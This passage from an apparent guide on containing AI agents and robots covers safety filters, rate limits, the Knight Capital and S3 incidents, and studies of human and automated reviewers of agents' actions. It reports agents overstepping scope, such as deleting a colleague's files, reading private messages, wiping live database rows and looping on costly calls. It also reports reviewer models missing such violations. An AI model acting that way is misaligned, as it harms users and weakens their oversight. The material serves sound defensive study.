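A filter of this design names the obstacle only once, at the start, because doing so takes too long to repeat at every step. Park and colleagues tested what happens if the obstacle then moves. Their own filter relies on an attention head inside the robot's model, a component that gives some parts of the image more weight than others. They found one that reliably picks out the object the robot is reaching for. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second.

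They judged the filters mainly by safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without any collision. Collision and completion rates can each mislead on their own. A robot that refuses to move hits nothing, and one that knocks over everything on the table may still deliver the bowl. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the results with a moving obstacle were:

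| Filter | Collided | Completed the task | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Obstacles located at every step | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

When the obstacle moved, the filter that located it only once prevented hardly any collisions, even with exact data from the simulator, because it kept using the obstacle's old position. With stationary obstacles, it did slightly better than the updated filter, with an average safe-success rate of 59.4% against 56.8%. A cap that depends on the situation therefore works well only if its latest measurement is still accurate.

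#### Protecting the whole arm

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended protection to the whole arm and anything it is holding. Its filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors, so it does not have to identify obstacles. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as *h* and checks it at hundreds of points spread over the arm and the held object.

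A fine map is slow to compute. Mapping the whole workspace in 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds per update, too slow to keep up with moving obstacles. Using 3-centimetre cells everywhere and 1-centimetre cells only around the task cut this to 8.5 milliseconds.

On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the earlier VLSA filter under the same rules, which differ somewhat from those in the original study. Their figures divide the trials into three outcomes:

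| Outcome | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 76.9% | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| No collision, task completed | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| No collision, task failed | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |

The two filters have nearly the same safe-success rate, but VLPSA had a third as many collisions and about twice as many trials in which the robot neither hit anything nor completed the task. For a robot handling sponges, VLSA may be the better choice, since it completed 68.1% of tasks overall, compared with 55.5% for VLPSA. Near people or glassware, VLPSA is clearly better because a collision is much worse than a harmless failure.

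Some of the harmless failures occurred because the model kept directing the robot toward an object that the filter would not let it touch. In one group of tasks, completion fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with VLPSA, although the safe-success rate rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. When the filter did not account for the object the robot was holding, avoidance dropped from 91.2% to 76.7%.

The filter kept a real robot arm clear of clutter, a ball and a person who repeatedly reached into the workspace, while the arm placed a banana in a bowl twice. These were demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate.

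### When the filter itself causes failure

The main evidence against relying on a filter alone comes from real robots. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, had an arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle always blocking the direct path. They ran two models 20 times on each task:

| Model and task | Completed without filter | Completed with filter |
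|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% |

The robot hit something in every trial without the filter and in none with it. The safe-success rate rose from zero in all four cases, but the filter made π0.5 almost useless.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the human demonstrations used in training, which all followed the direct path. When the filter pushed the arm off that path, the model had no examples for its new position. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem in simulation, where their filter sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the training data. Slowing an arm down caused similar trouble in *FreeSpeed*. The effect may have been stronger in Huang and colleagues' trials because the obstacle forced the filter to intervene every time.

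The remedy was more varied demonstrations. Huang and colleagues kept the number the same but had people follow curved paths or pass obstacles on different sides. With the filter on, the retrained models completed between 65% and 90% of trials, still without a collision. Each case had only 20 trials, but a rise from 5% to 65% or more is too large to be luck.

The filter was still necessary after varied training. When the researchers switched it off, the retrained π0.5 avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of the sponge trials, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. A designer who adds a filter to bound harm should also plan for training to recover the lost capability.

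#### Filters that take instructions in words

All these filters prevent only collisions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter meant to follow any safety rule a user types, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It uses a trained model to estimate whether an action will lead to a violation, rather than calculating a distance while the robot works, so it can't guarantee that the robot will follow the rule.

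In 50 simulated scenes where the robot had to move a block, this filter cut the share of trials with a collision from 76% to 46%. But task completion fell from 100% to 60% when the filter had exact object positions, and to 40% when it had only camera images. The tradeoff was much worse on a wiping task, where collisions fell from 84% to 48% with exact positions and to 72% with images, while the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to less than 9%.

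The researchers also asked eleven models that read images and text to judge whether a scene already broke a rule. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations. Another model caught 85.6% but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe scenes. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%, but OpenAI has since replaced it, so current models may do better. A filter that relies on a model's judgement will still repeat that model's errors.

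### Limits on force

A robot can't keep its distance from something it has to touch. When it plugs in a cable or wipes a whiteboard, the danger is pressing too hard. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits force instead. The agent was a general-purpose model, usually GPT-6 Astra, which needs seconds for each decision. The force on a plug can change within hundredths of a second, so the harness has to react between decisions.

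The harness divides each movement into small steps, 20 or 50 a second depending on the robot, and reads the force before each one. If the force in any direction is above a soft limit, normally 10 newtons, and the next step would increase it, the harness drops the part of the step in that direction. Movement along the surface or away from it continues, so the agent can slide a plug across a panel to find the socket. The arm also gives slightly, like a spring, so that a small position error does not produce a large force. At 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms, the harness abandons the movement and cancels all queued commands.

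On a real arm, the agent fully inserted 136 of 150 plugs of 15 types. In simulated contact tasks, removing both the springiness and the soft limit lowered success from 95% to 62.5% and raised the typical peak force from 9.7 to 28.6 newtons. Shan and colleagues removed the two together, so we don't know how much of the change was due to the limit. They also counted some runs with excessive force as failures, which may explain part of the drop in success. Still, the robot completed more tasks when it pressed more gently, as did the robots that hit fewer obstacles.

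The agent can change the soft limit itself. Its instructions call for 10 newtons while searching for the socket and 20 while aligning the plug, or 25 for larger plugs. This flexibility is useful because no single value suits both stages, but the soft limit restrains the agent only if the agent sets it sensibly. If the agent mistakes a circuit board for the socket, it may raise the limit while pressing on the board. Only the 50-newton limit holds regardless of the agent's judgment, so a designer has to use that figure to work out the worst case. Where 50 newtons could break something, the harness should also cap the soft limit at a lower value.

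### What carries over to software agents

A few of a software agent's actions do have a measurable margin. If the shop sets a minimum price of $700 for the $900 laptop, *h* can be the current price minus $700. With γ = 0.2, the agent could cut the price by at most $40 the first time, and by at most $10 once the price had reached $750.

Most of the worst actions have no such margin. A command that deletes the wrong customer's record may differ from the correct one by a single digit, and no measurement falls gradually towards zero as the agent gets closer to sending it. Tabbara and colleagues point out that robots have this problem too, since a fixed distance can't express rules against spilling a drink or putting a heavy object on a fragile one. Projection also fails, because a wrong deletion has no nearest safe version.

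Masking and replacement do carry over, because they need only a yes or no for each action. The shop's harness can withhold the delete tool whenever the latest backup is more than a day old, and it can refuse a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. These limits change with the situation, as a robot's do, but they depend on facts the harness can look up rather than on a distance. Those facts can also go stale, so the harness should check the backup just before deleting, not at the start of the session.

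Limits can cause similar trouble for software agents to what filters caused for π0.5. An agent whose examples all show refunds going through may handle a refusal badly, like the models in the ROSClaw trials that kept resending a blocked command. The designer should therefore measure how much work the agent completes with the limits switched on, and include refused actions among its examples.

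## Limiting speed and totals

An agent can issue many wrong refunds that each fit under the $200 cap, so the harness also has to limit how fast the agent acts and how much it can do in total.

### The bound under a rate limit

Programmers often build a rate limit as a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens, and each action uses one. The harness adds tokens at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait.

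An agent that has done nothing for a while can therefore take *b* actions at once, which is its burst allowance. If it goes wrong at that moment and someone stops it after a time *T*, it can use the *b* tokens it started with and the *rT* tokens that arrive in the meantime. If no action can do more than *h* of harm, then:

actions ≤ *b* + *rT*

total harm ≤ *h* × (*b* + *rT*)

Say the shop allows a burst of 5 refunds and 10 more an hour, and an employee checks the refund log every two hours. The agent can issue at most 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 refunds before the employee sees them. With the $200 cap, the shop can lose at most $5,000. It can lower that figure in several ways:

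| Change | Most refunds | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $5,000 |
| Halve the cap to $100 | 25 | $2,500 |
| Halve the detection time to one hour | 15 | $3,000 |
| Halve the rate to 5 an hour | 15 | $3,000 |

Halving the detection time does not reduce the burst, so here it saves slightly less than halving the cap. The difference is relatively smaller with a faster agent. At 100 refunds an hour, the worst case is $41,000, which falls to $21,000 with half the detection time and $20,500 with half the cap. Faster detection may also be cheaper. Based on the earlier figures, lowering the cap from $200 to $100 would cost the shop another $264 a month because more refunds would go to employees, while checking the log every hour would not delay any customer.

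*T* is the least reliable number in the formula because it depends on when employees are working. If the agent misreads the returns policy at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it has 63 hours and can issue 635 refunds, worth up to $127,000. A limit on the total reduces this. With at most 15 refunds a day, the agent could issue 60 over those four calendar days, worth up to $12,000. If an employee had to reset the count, the agent would stop after 15, worth up to $3,000.

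A daily limit that resets at midnight lets the agent use two days' allowance within a few hours. It can issue 15 refunds in the hour before midnight and 15 more in the hour and a half after it, so the shop can lose $6,000 in two and a half hours. Counting the refunds in the previous 24 hours prevents this. The count should also cover the whole shop and survive restarts. If four agents each have their own allowance, the worst case is four times as large. If the count restarts with each session, an agent that crashes repeatedly gets a new allowance each time.

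The harness can treat an empty bucket as a warning, stopping the agent and calling someone instead of letting it continue at the permitted rate. An agent stuck in a loop would empty the bucket within seconds and cost the shop at most five refunds, or $1,000. However, this rule would also stop the agent on a busy morning. An agent that issues six wrong refunds an hour never empties the bucket, so only the limit on total refunds or an employee will stop it.

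### Count, value and net change

A limit on the number of refunds counts a $5 refund the same as a $200 refund. A limit on their combined value protects the shop's money more directly, but a $1,000 limit would still let the agent send $1 each to 1,000 customers, and someone would have to sort out those refunds.

A limit on net change restricts how far a value can end up from where it started. If the laptop's price must stay within 10% of that morning's price, the harness blocks the second of ten successive 10% cuts. The agent could still move the price back and forth between $810 and $900 all day unless the harness also limits the number of changes.

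Net change can also hide errors that offset each other. If the agent adds 500 mugs to one stock record and takes 500 off another, the shop's total stock has not changed, but both records are wrong. The harness should apply the limit to each record separately, or limit the gross change, which is the sum of all changes regardless of direction.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that the firm did not own and would have to buy back. The net position, the difference between the two amounts, was $350 million. The gross position, their sum, was $6.65 billion, 19 times as large. Knight lost more than $460 million.

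The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router had used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using the function in 2003, moved the counter elsewhere in the program in 2005, and left the old code on its servers without retesting it.

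In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the old function's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Orders with the switch on started the old function on that server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had bought or sold enough.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The average trade covered about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, less than the shop's cap on a single refund. The lost counter had limited the total, whereas a limit on the size of each order would have let nearly all of these trades through.

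Knight had several warnings, but none of them could stop an order. In the hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw on the firm's main risk screen that a large position was building up. The screen could not block orders, raised no automatic alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to know them.

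The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit on its gross position, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The gross position grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit could have stopped the orders within about a second. If Knight had then lost 7% of the $2 million, as it did of the full position, the accident would have cost about $140,000. The account also held positions from other sources, so enforcing the limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading.

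While the router was still running, Knight's engineers tried to find the fault. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight did have some limits that stopped trading, such as one that automatically shut down some strategies in one trading group when their losses passed a threshold. After a separate error cost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight changed the program responsible so that it stopped quoting prices after a single trade. In the formula, that program had a burst allowance of one and a rate of zero. But Knight applied the fix only to that program and did not check which of its other programs needed one.

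### Amazon's missing servers

Amazon's outage on 28 February 2017 began with a single command, so a limit on the number of commands would not have prevented it. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an engineer meant to remove a few servers from a billing process for S3, which stores files for other companies. The engineer entered one input incorrectly and removed a larger set of servers, including many that kept track of where every file in the region was.

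The affected systems needed a full restart. S3 could not retrieve files for nearly three hours, and it took more than four hours to recover completely. AWS had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for many years, and they had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected.

AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. Suppose a system has 100 servers and needs at least 60. Removing one server a minute gives engineers 40 minutes to notice a mistake, and a minimum of 60 blocks the forty-first removal even if nobody notices. The slower pace still helps if the minimum is out of date, which can easily happen when a system grows quickly.

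For the first two hours of the outage, AWS could not update its public status page because the program for updating it depended on S3. An agent's stop button and alarms should therefore not depend on anything the agent can break.

### An agent's own running costs

An agent can also cause a large loss by using services that charge for each call. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, is the original source for one such case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a newsletter article from a small firm that runs agents, gives the details. A financial company used an agent to reconcile discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour,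 which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

Each call cost about $3.30, so a cap on the price of a single call would not have helped unless it was very low. The agent was making at least four calls a second, so a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it in under a minute, at a cost of about $670. Churchill argues for checking such a limit before every paid call, because a spending alert comes only after the money is spent. A spending cap would not necessarily have protected the company's transactions, because even a few wrong changes to a live database can do damage.

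A cap that the AI provider enforces on a company's whole account would cover both a runaway agent and a thief using stolen access. A cap in the company's own harness would not limit the thief, whose calls do not pass through it. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that thieves who hijack and resell companies' AI access have left victims with bills of over $100,000 in a day.

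### How exchanges slow and stop trading

Stock exchanges and trading firms use four main devices to limit speed and totals:

- A circuit breaker pauses the whole market. In the United States, when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls by a set percentage, trading in shares and options stops for 15 minutes, as IFLR's *PRIMER* explains. The first trigger is a fall of 7%.
- A price band prevents trades in one share at prices too far from its recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, the exchange may pause trading in that share.
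- A message throttle limits how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm or program can send in a given time.
- A kill switch cancels all the outstanding orders of a firm or program and blocks new ones.

A message throttle suits software stuck in a loop because it works without anyone judging whether the orders make sense. Citigroup's automatic controls suspended most of its erroneous orders because the system was sending messages too fast, even though an algorithm was already splitting the sale into small pieces. A kill switch would have helped Knight, which left its router connected during the 45 minutes it spent looking for the fault.

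Limits based on normal conditions can trigger far more often in unusual ones. According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, price bands led to trading pauses in 1.4% of the stocks on the two main American exchanges in January 2020, and in over 28% in March, when the pandemic reached the markets.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A halt may also encourage the behavior it is meant to contain. If traders fear they won't be able to sell during a pause, they may sell sooner and push the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

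In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the circuit breaker, prices became much more volatile and trading surged as the market neared the trigger, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall.

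Other researchers have found the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short pauses on two large European exchanges and found no sign of a magnet effect. Trading slowed and volatility fell as the trigger approached. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found that limits on price movements calmed trading.

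American circuit breakers stopped the whole market on four days in March 2020, and analysts disagree about what happened just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as the market neared the trigger. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by an association of stock exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading before the halts, and that selling pressure eased and trading costs fell afterwards. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately when trading reopened, as did purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

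China's market-wide circuit breakers did worse in January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts on 4 and 7 January failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of Chinese stocks near their own upper price limits. By one measure, the pull of those limits grew six-fold as the whole market neared a trading halt.

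These findings can't settle the question, partly because nobody can observe the same day without a circuit breaker. Clapham's sample is much larger than the four American days, but it covers brief pauses in individual securities, where a trader who has to wait loses little. The magnet effect may therefore occur mostly with halts that trap a lot of people at once. The design of the trigger may also matter. In the mathematical model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of price.

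The magnet effect occurs only if someone can see the limit coming and gain by acting before it. Knight's router could not do this, and neither can most software loops. An AI agent that can read its remaining allowance might, for example, hurry to settle doubtful claims before its refunds run out. None of these studies tested this, but the shop could check its log to see whether the last few refunds before each limit are wrong more often than the rest.

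### The cost of slower work

A rate limit costs nothing while work arrives more slowly than the limit allows. The cost comes when many requests arrive together. Suppose a bad batch of mugs produces 40 valid claims at 9 a.m. With a burst of 5 and a rate of 10 an hour, the agent settles the last one at 12.30 p.m., and the average customer waits about an hour and a half. Different settings compare as follows, leaving aside any daily total:

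| Burst | Rate per hour | Detection time | Most the shop can lose | Time to settle 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 hours | $5,000 | 3 h 30 min |
| 15 | 5 | 2 hours | $5,000 | 5 h |
| 20 | 10 | 2 hours | $8,000 | 2 h |
| 5 | 20 | 1 hour | $5,000 | 1 h 45 min |

If the shop halves the detection time, it can double the agent's speed without increasing the worst loss. A larger burst helps with small peaks, but if the shop lowers the rate to allow it, large peaks take longer to clear.

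#### When speed is the safe course

In some emergencies, acting slowly does more harm than acting wrongly. If a supplier recalls an ingredient and the shop has to take 300 foods off sale, a limit of 10 changes an hour after a burst of 5 would leave the last one on sale for more than 29 hours. Wrongly taking a food off sale loses the shop a few orders, so the harness can give that action its own, much larger allowance. Keeping this allowance separate also prevents the agent from using it up on routine work.

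Trading firms have a similar problem after an accident. A kill switch stops an unwanted position from growing, but the firm still holds the position and may need to trade to get rid of it. A switch that blocked every order would block those trades too, so the firm needs a way to send orders that reduce the position.

Such exceptions need their own limits, because people and agents can be wrong about which actions reduce harm. Knight's engineers removed the new software to contain the fault, but this spread the fault to seven more servers. If they had changed one server first and watched the result, they would have been more likely to notice the mistake before changing the others.

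#### Work left half done

A limit can also stop an agent partway through a job. If the agent has to update 200 prices after a tax change and the harness stops it after 120, customers pay the new tax on some products and not on others. Or the agent might cancel a customer's order to replace it with a corrected one, then reach the limit before creating the new order.

The harness can prevent this by reserving the allowance for the whole job before the first step. If the job needs 200 changes and only 120 remain, the harness blocks the job and gives the agent the reason. The agent must declare the size of the job in advance, which it can't always do. For open-ended work, the designer can mark points where stopping is safe and have the harness stop the agent only there. The worst case then has to include whatever the agent can do before it reaches the next safe point.

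Restarting an agent after a stop is also risky. When S3 recovered, some of the services that relied on it needed extra time to clear their backlogs. If a harness queues an agent's calls during a stop and then releases them all at once, it defeats the rate limit, and some of the calls may be out of date. For example, an employee may already have refunded a customer whose claim is still in the queue. The harness should discard the queued calls and have the agent check the current state before it continues.

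### When one action is enough

None of these limits protects against a single irreversible action, such as the one transfer in which Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens. A useful agent has a burst allowance of at least one, so its first action runs immediately. If that action deletes the shop's customer database, neither a limit of one deletion a day nor noticing within a second reduces the damage.

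In the formula, *b* + *rT* is at least one for any agent that does work, so the harm can always reach *h*. Counting effects instead of calls helps when one call has many parts, as in the case of Amazon's servers, because the harness can then carry out a few parts at a time. A single action such as an email or a payment can't be split up this way, so the designer has to reduce *h*, remove the tool, or hold the action until someone has reviewed it.

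## Deciding when to ask for confirmation

A harness can hold an action until a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, approves it. This helps only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong, and it takes the reviewer's time even when nothing is. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

chance of harm × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of asking

Suppose the shop lets its agent change prices in bulk. One change in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful change costs $5,000, so without review the shop loses an average of $5 per change. Each request for confirmation costs $1, which is a minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour, so asking saves money only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of the harmful changes. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves $0.68 per change, which is less than the cost of asking, while one who catches 89% saves $4.45.

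The same rule gives the confirmation threshold, the loss above which the harness should ask. The threshold is about $7,350 with a reviewer who catches 13.6% and about $1,120 with one who catches 89%. The loss is whatever remains after undoing the action, so a change the shop can reverse in a second rarely justifies a prompt.

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. With these false alarms included, the value of asking is:

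chance of harm × catch rate × loss − chance of no harm × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm − cost of asking

If each false alarm costs the shop $20 in delay, a reviewer who wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless changes adds 8 cents to the cost of each review. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 10% adds $2. At about 17%, even the reviewer with the 89% catch rate is no longer worth consulting.

Requiring approval lowers the average loss but not *h*, the largest loss that one action can cause. The reviewer may approve the worst permitted price change, so the designer still has to count the full loss from that change against the loss budget.

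### An experiment with 1,053 reviewers

The two catch rates come from a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than individual commands. However, nearly all the commands may have been safe, and people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

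To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran either way.

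The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, a model that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that a person had approved, while people caught only six that auto mode had allowed. In the shop's example, having a person check as well would therefore save another 3 cents per price change, but each prompt would cost $1.

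People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called approval fatigue. If the prompts caused the decline and it was steady, each one lowered the catch rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. If each later prompt carried an expected loss of $5, one unnecessary prompt would cost the shop about 1.2 cents on each of them, or 60 cents over the next 50.

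Asking about every action can therefore be less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no errors for the first 25 prompts and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt. When the harness asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. Only the general pattern is likely to carry over, because the result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue and the simulated reviewer starts out far more reliable than Anthropic's testers were.

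Fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without confirmation, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts disabled. Without an automated reviewer, many users would likely let the agent act with no review.

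#### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can run read-only commands and edit files inside the project without review. For everything else, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

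A quick check first passes or flags each action, and the model then reasons about only the flagged ones before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have refused 8.5%, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Adding the second look cut that to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases of overreach it also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. If a false alarm costs $20 and the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the second look is worth having for losses up to about $15,600. For larger losses, the shop would do better with the quick check alone.

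When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

#### Effects on harm and output

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users also produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program).

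Neither comparison is an experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who prefer auto mode may do different work or more of it. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

The experiment with testers is stronger evidence, but it also has limits. Anthropic sells the product and chose the commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have hurt them, and they may have been less attentive than they would be at work. A shop owner reviewing large refunds from the shop's own account would probably catch more than 13.6% of the bad ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even so, the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the automated reviewer's 89% is so wide that the automated reviewer would probably still do better on clearly dangerous commands.

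According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

An automated reviewer does much worse when an action looks ordinary and is wrong only because of something the user never mentioned. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in software operations. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without mentioning that some belong to a colleague.

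The agent made 253 changes in these tasks, and 81.0% of those that exceeded the permitted scope were not blocked. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which were never sent to the reviewer. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the violations, and it refused 31.9% of the harmless actions.

These figures don't contradict the 89%, because Anthropic planted plainly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues chose cases where the request did not settle what was allowed. Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so the benchmark can't show whether a person would have done better. The user who made the request does have the advantage of knowing whose files they meant.

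Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in late 2026 with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex 93%, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code 80%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

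The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, for example that the agent could delete only files owned by Alex. They had the same reviewers judge the same recorded actions with and without it:

| Reviewer | Violations missed, original request | Violations missed, scope stated | Harmless actions refused, original request | Harmless actions refused, scope stated |
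|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

At Claude Code's original rates, the reviewer would save the shop $1.65 per price change but cost it $8.39 in false alarms. With the scope stated, it would save $4.60 and cost 40 cents. A stronger model did not reliably help. One such model cut Claude Code's misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it returned no verdict on many actions, which the product treats as a block. It also refused 134 of 224 harmless actions in another test, up from 23.

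Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents redid all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three attempted an out-of-scope action. They also finished more of the work correctly. Codex, for example, reached the right final state in 99% of tasks, up from 34%.

Real users will do less well, because the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key. But one question at the start, such as "Should I refund everyone who bought this mug, or only customers who reported a breakage?", could prevent errors that dozens of later prompts would not.

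The reviewer can also approve actions that it has itself rated as poorly authorised. When the scope was stated, Codex rated 30 of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A harness can avoid this by refusing any action outside the stated scope, however harmless it looks.

### Rules written in advance

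Users could also set standing rules, so that the harness asks only where they want it to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

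One group approved or refused every action. For another, an automated reviewer let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the person. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
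|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than asking each time. The time saved was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because writing the rules took time.

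The rules protected people poorly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 more overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

Private information is the clearest case. The task never required the assistant to read any, so people could have chosen "never" without hindering the task, but only ten of the 35 did. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the assistant read their private messages.

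People who had written rules approved overreach 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw every action. The reason can't be determined from the study, but perhaps they trusted an assistant that already had rules to follow. The day was also fictional, and the categories were so broad that someone who wants the assistant to pay for a taxi but not a lounge pass can't express that with one rule for spending. A rule such as "never spend more than $15 without asking, and never more than $100" would come closer to expressing it.

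All three groups felt about equally in control, so a designer can't judge a set of permissions by how safe its users feel.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

The shop could ask for confirmation only before actions it can't undo. If fewer than one action in 100 is irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, this would remove nearly all the prompts and leave the reviewer fresh for the rest.

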